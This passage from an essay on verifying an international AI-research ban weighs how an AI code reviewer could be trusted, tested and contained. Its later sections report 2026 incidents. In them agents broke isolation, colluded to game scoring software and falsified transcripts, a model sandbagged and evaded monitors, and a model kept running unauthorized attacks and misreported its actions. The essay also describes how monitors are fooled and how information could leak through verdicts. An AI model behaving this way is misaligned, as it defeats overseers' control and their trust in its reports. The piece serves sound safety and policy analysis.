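An inspectorate could leave the power to act entirely to people, as the MIRI treaty does. In practice, the line between reading and acting is less sharp, because an AI reviewing a large body of code may need to run programs, open files and direct other AIs. Inspectors would have to decide which of these it may do and enforce the limits with ordinary security software.

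### Scher's conditions for an AI code reviewer

Scher's three conditions for an AI code reviewer are that it is skilled enough, hard to manipulate and not trying to sabotage verification.

Skill is the easiest to check, because inspectors can test the reviewer on programs they have already judged. Going by the experiments on predicting research results, current models would do fairly well with familiar methods and much worse with unfamiliar ones. To test resistance to manipulation, inspectors can pay experts to attack the reviewer. The experts are unlikely to find every weakness, since even the strengthened Go programs lost to new attacks.

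Sabotage is the hardest to test for. A reviewer that intended to sabotage inspections would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognized a test. Inspectors could plant fake violations among the real code, as they might to keep human specialists alert. If the reviewer couldn't tell them from real ones and secretly let through one violation in ten, it would catch all of 50 planted violations with a probability of only

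0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

An honest reviewer also makes mistakes, so the inspectors would look for missed violations that its known skill couldn't explain. But planted violations would not expose a reviewer that protected only one company or country, unless the inspectors happened to plant some in that party's code.

Under these conditions, a code reviewer has to report truthfully whether a program breaks a written rule, but it doesn't have to understand what is good for humanity. Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would mean solving most of the problems of friendly AI, but their objection applied to a machine that had to respect the values of billions of people.

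### A reviewer that the ban would forbid

The reviewer's skill creates a different problem, because Scher would bar AI chips from running models that can do restricted research. For permitted models, he suggests leaving the relevant material out of the training data, making a trained model forget it, or training the model to refuse such work, though he notes that none of these methods is yet robust. The first two would also leave a reviewer without the knowledge it needs to recognize a violation. With the third, a reviewer could judge forbidden code and refuse to write any, but someone who stole its weights might be able to remove the refusal.

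The inspectorate's exemption to run such a model could be small. Suppose the reviewer processes a million tokens for each of a million experiments a month. At 10,000 tokens per chip per second, the most a chip could produce in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example, the work would take about 40 chips. At 1 percent of that speed, it would take about 4,000. Either way, one or two guarded buildings could hold the chips, and the two governments could jointly watch every machine that ran the model.

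Theft is the main danger. A covert project that stole the weights would gain a skilled AI researcher that needs few chips to run. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by using less capable reviewers wherever they were good enough. A specialized model like the small one that Mule and colleagues trained might be enough for familiar methods, though not for unfamiliar ones.

The exemption also looks worse the later the ban begins, because the best existing model might already be able to automate most AI research. Even then, the inspectorate would have no reason to train a stronger model to review work by today's researchers.

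### Limits on the reviewer

The simplest precaution is to freeze the reviewer's weights. Both governments can then compare hashes to confirm that the model in use is the one inspectors tested. Turchin cites an argument by Alex Mennen that an AI which doesn't improve itself is easier to align, because people can monitor its goals more easily and its interpretation of those goals has less room to drift from theirs.

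A frozen reviewer becomes outdated as the field advances, though, and evaders can tailor their methods to it because it doesn't change. Inspectors could give it descriptions of new methods to read along with the code. If that stopped being enough, they would have to train a better reviewer, which would require some of the research the treaty restricts.

Inspectors could also clear the reviewer's memory after each case, so that it couldn't carry out a plan over many cases or reveal what it had learned about one company while examining another. But a reviewer with no memory would be bad at noticing a forbidden method that somebody had spread over many small changes. Inspectors could therefore keep a running record of suspicious signs in a separate file that people can read and edit, and the reviewer would see only the parts they let it see.

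Allowing only yes-or-no answers gives the reviewer less opportunity to persuade people or leak secrets. But an inspector who gets a bare "yes" on a six-month project may have to search the whole project for the violation. A reasonable compromise would be to let the reviewer add the line numbers of the suspicious code, without any explanation. Human specialists would then have to judge that code themselves.

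Reviewers from rival developers could check one another, which would make collusion harder. These checks would help most if the developers had used different data and training methods. But competition doesn't guarantee that the companies' models are trustworthy. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehavior by AI agents, involving all the major AI companies.

### Scientist AI

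All these limits assume that the reviewer might have aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building an AI that has none, called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. An inspector might give it a program and ask how likely the program is to use a training method missing from the approved list.

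Bengio and colleagues think that current training can give models goals that nobody specified. Models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like. Their design is meant to remove both influences. Software first rewrites the training material so that most sentences become records of who claimed what, and when. Only measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts. If somebody in a novel begs not to die, the Predictor learns to explain why a person would write that, not to make the same plea. Developers then train the Predictor to fit this fixed evidence, and never reward it for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

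Ordinary code that people can audit would decide what to ask the Predictor and what to do with the answers. Before releasing an answer, this code would have the Predictor estimate how likely the answer is to cause a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. It would withhold the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld > *α*,

where *α* is a limit that people set in advance. If releasing the answer raised the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference would be about 2.3 on the natural logarithmic scale.

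The safety argument is statistical. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would usually have to give many wrong answers that all erred in the same direction. Only a tiny share of possible Predictors would do this, and nothing in training favors them. Bengio and colleagues state these claims as mathematical assumptions and prove that, if they hold, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor.

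This argument works best for failures that require many coordinated errors, which should be rare. To protect a covert project for a year, for example, a reviewer might have to misjudge hundreds of its programs while still judging everyone else's accurately. The argument is weaker for a single mistake about a crucial new method, which needs no coordination. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. It measures safety against the best prediction that the available data support, but that prediction may be wrong, and there are no data on how anyone built AGI.

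The proposal is also far from finished. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that rewrites the training material must achieve, but don't give a complete method for achieving it. They also require that nobody has chosen the data to mislead the Predictor, but a state that wanted to weaken the monitor would have good reason to do this. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger safety system, with partly independent controls that would supplement its assessments.

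Even a perfectly honest Predictor would still have the problem of the forbidden reviewer, because a covert project could ask it which of a hundred training methods was most likely to work and then use the answers to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule out human misuse or use of the Predictor within an agentic system. If Scientist AI succeeds, the reviewer would be less likely to deceive inspectors, but inspectors would have to guard it as closely as any other capable model.

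### Whether the models of 2026 are good enough

An incident in July 2026 is evidence against using current models as the monitor. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although many recognized that this was outside their assigned task.

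Much of the agents' cooperation aimed to deceive the software that scored their work. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The agents wrongly expected the scoring software to read their transcripts, so they also looked for ways to falsify them. METR estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified passages, though all the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot.

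The investigation afterwards is just as informative for a treaty, because treaty inspectors might also have to use one AI to judge the work of another. Three outside researchers had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident.

The AI reviewers made many mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to private software under a harmless description, and the reviewer did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because the other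 agents had approved it.

METR noticed no reviewer lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The reviewers fell short of Scher's first condition, skill, and nobody could tell whether they met the condition about sabotage. However, METR judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example equally thoroughly would cost around $300,000 a month, which any treaty organization could afford.

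OpenAI's next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. Developers can learn a lot about a model from its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly in an evaluation, it did so undetected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

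These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed, so they don't show that it would deceive anyone on its own. But inspectors who used Astra as a reviewer couldn't take a clean chain of thought as proof of honesty. Future models' reasoning may be even harder to check. Fortune (2026) reported that a new design feature in Astra, the looped transformer, alarmed several safety experts because other companies might extend it until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for an industry standard to keep reasoning readable. An inspectorate could set such a standard for its own reviewers, and choose a somewhat weaker model if its reasoning was easier to check.

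An AI reviewer might also act outside its authorized scope. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity work with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it kept attacking after testers had explicitly told it the target was out of bounds. AISI cautioned that Astra might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, inspectors couldn't rely on a reviewer like this to stay within scope, because they couldn't be sure when it would treat a case as real.

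OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. A monitor's AI would need, among other things, to stay within its authorized tasks and report its actions honestly, and a leading company had failed to train its newest model to do either reliably.

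Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and resisting manipulation by users or by instructions hidden in documents. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the results are hard to reconcile with AISI's, but the settings were very different. Ordinary coding is closer to a reviewer's job than a simulated cyberattack is. GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation also shows that testers can catch some bad behavior before a model goes into use.

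AI may also help make its successors safer. In the experiment that IFP cites, Anthropic's models made far more progress on an open safety problem than two human researchers did, but the researchers could measure progress on that problem. Nobody has a reliable measure for hidden sabotage, so work on it will be harder to automate, and people would have to trust the AI researchers in much the same way they trust the reviewer.

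This evidence rules out using a current model as the only reviewer, but not as a first reader if people review what it flags and inspectors plant violations to measure what it misses. The reviewer would also do better without tools or contact with other AIs, since most of the worst behavior in 2026 came from agents with a lot of freedom to act.

### Tampering by a host state

A trustworthy reviewer is useless if it receives false records. The country that hosts a data center controls the building, the power supply and most of the staff, so it could replace a monitoring device, alter its readings, or keep forbidden code from reaching the reviewer. Scher lists this as a separate difficulty because inspectors have to confirm that the right review takes place every time.

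*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends devices that both governments have vetted. Engineers would publish the designs, so that each government and outside experts could search them for flaws. Inspectors would scan manufactured chips and compare their layout with the published design to check whether a supplier had secretly added something. The computers that analyze the results would be kept in small clusters that both sides could physically secure. Reliable scanning is still a research problem, and no leading AI chips use the proposed designs yet.

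Security features built into AI chips would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips do, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' suppliers. Governments might also have to replace existing chips that weren't secure enough. Separate devices attached to the cables are easier to add and inspect. According to the paper, states could probably get around both kinds of technology until engineers develop and test them much more. Until then, verification would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

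OpenAI's experience shows how hard this is even without a hostile government. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. An inspectorate could test its equipment the same way.

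The July incident suggests that inspectors should also keep a copy of every record on machines that the people and AIs under inspection can't reach. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' messages for the investigators, agents had gained administrator access to part of the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had significantly altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

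### Hidden loyalties

A developer could train a reviewer to protect one country or company while treating everyone else honestly. This hidden loyalty might affect only rare cases, so ordinary tests would probably miss it. If it affected one program in a million, inspectors who tested 10,000 randomly chosen programs would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights.

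The developer is most likely to be American or Chinese, and each government would suspect the other's models. The best protection is to let each government supply its own model as a reviewer, and to examine any program that either model flags. An American model with a hidden loyalty might pass forbidden American research, but the Chinese model would not share that loyalty. Two reviewers would produce more false alarms than one, and a disloyal model could falsely flag the other country's programs. Human specialists from both countries would have to settle those cases.

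This arrangement doesn't help if both models come from the same original model, or if a third party has tampered with both. The inspectorate would need a record of where each model's data and weights came from. It could also employ outside testers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on secure access, conflicts of interest and disputes. A treaty could adopt similar rules, though its testers would need a legal right to enter without the company's invitation.

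### Leaks and output limits

The reviewer would see the trade secrets of every company it examined, and possibly some military secrets. Its operators or the AI itself could steal them. AI agents have already published private material. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites.

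A strict limit on outgoing data would protect model weights very well. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could cut secret transmissions from the inspectors' sealed computers to thousands of bits per second, for less than 1 percent of a data center's cost. At 1 kilobit per second, a model that takes up a trillion bytes would need

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years.

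The same limit does little to protect algorithms, because a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method could leak out in 80 seconds. Yes-or-no verdicts are safer but still carry some information. If a reviewer judged a million programs a month and flagged one in a thousand, its choice of which ones to flag could convey at most about 11,400 bits a month, or 1.4 kilobytes. That is enough for a short page of text if someone outside saw the flags and knew how to decode them. Inspectors could reduce the risk by releasing verdicts in batches and showing them to as few people as possible.

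Output limits don't stop a person from walking out with a disk, so the inspectorate would also need guards and searches. Companies would still have to accept that inspectors will remember some of what they see.

### Use of the monitor for repression

Even if a monitor did exactly what its overseers wanted, they could use it to oppress people. Scher warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Software that reads researchers' messages to find secret AI projects could also find critics of the government. Turchin calls his own proposal a global surveillance state and lists corruption and the private use of government AI among its dangers. Better alignment with the overseers wouldn't prevent this and might make it worse, because the monitor would carry out orders that human officials might refuse or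 reveal to journalists.

The mechanisms differ greatly in how much power they give a government. A meter on a data center's cables is of little use for tracking dissidents, and Scher thinks whistleblower programs would be hard to abuse. Employee monitoring, searches and interviews are much riskier. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants, and that a researcher's own country oversee interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes restricting monitoring to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring several approvals matters most for chips that inspectors can switch off remotely, because whoever controlled the switch could threaten every business that used the chips.

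Lie detectors would be among the most dangerous tools if they worked. *Plan A*, a list of further research from one of the plan's developers, supports speeding up work on them if it happens openly, so that no single person or government controls the technology. But openness wouldn't stop a dictator from using lie detectors on his own citizens, so a treaty that permitted them would have to limit who may question whom, and about what.

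### The gap between a trusted reviewer and an aligned superintelligence

People who released a superintelligence to act freely would need to get its goals right the first time, because they might be unable to check its work or stop it. Even one that did what they intended 95 percent of the time could be a disaster. An inspectorate can hold a code reviewer to a much lower standard, because experts can examine the programs it flags, inspectors can measure how many planted violations it misses, and either government can insist on replacing it. A reviewer that honestly reported 95 percent of violations would be very useful.

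Premise 4 therefore doesn't hold for a monitor whose skills are divided among several systems and people. The reviewer needs some of the abilities of an AI researcher, but human investigators can supply most of the strategy. Premise 5 is wrong about a closely confined reviewer, which can do harm by approving forbidden work but can do little else. It is much closer to true of an agent with the power to enforce the ban. Premise 6 fails because success with a reviewer doesn't carry over to superintelligence. If a reviewer is only about as capable as the experts who check it, most of its safety comes from those checks and its lack of power, and both would be inadequate against a system far more intelligent than any human.

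OpenAI manages its own models on a similar principle, combining alignment with containment, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous actions (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Engadget reports that the company has also written that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". A ban would make this layered approach more secure by limiting lawful models to those people could still check.

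Aligning the reviewer becomes nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence once people can no longer tell whether the reviewer's verdicts are right. This could happen if evaders developed a much stronger AI and the inspectorate built another to match it, or if research became too complicated for human experts to follow. Inspectors would then have to trust the reviewer without being able to test its honesty on the cases that mattered. Some security problems are just as hard with a weak reviewer. A model of ordinary ability can have a hidden loyalty, and a government that controls the building can deceive an honest AI just as it can deceive an honest inspector.
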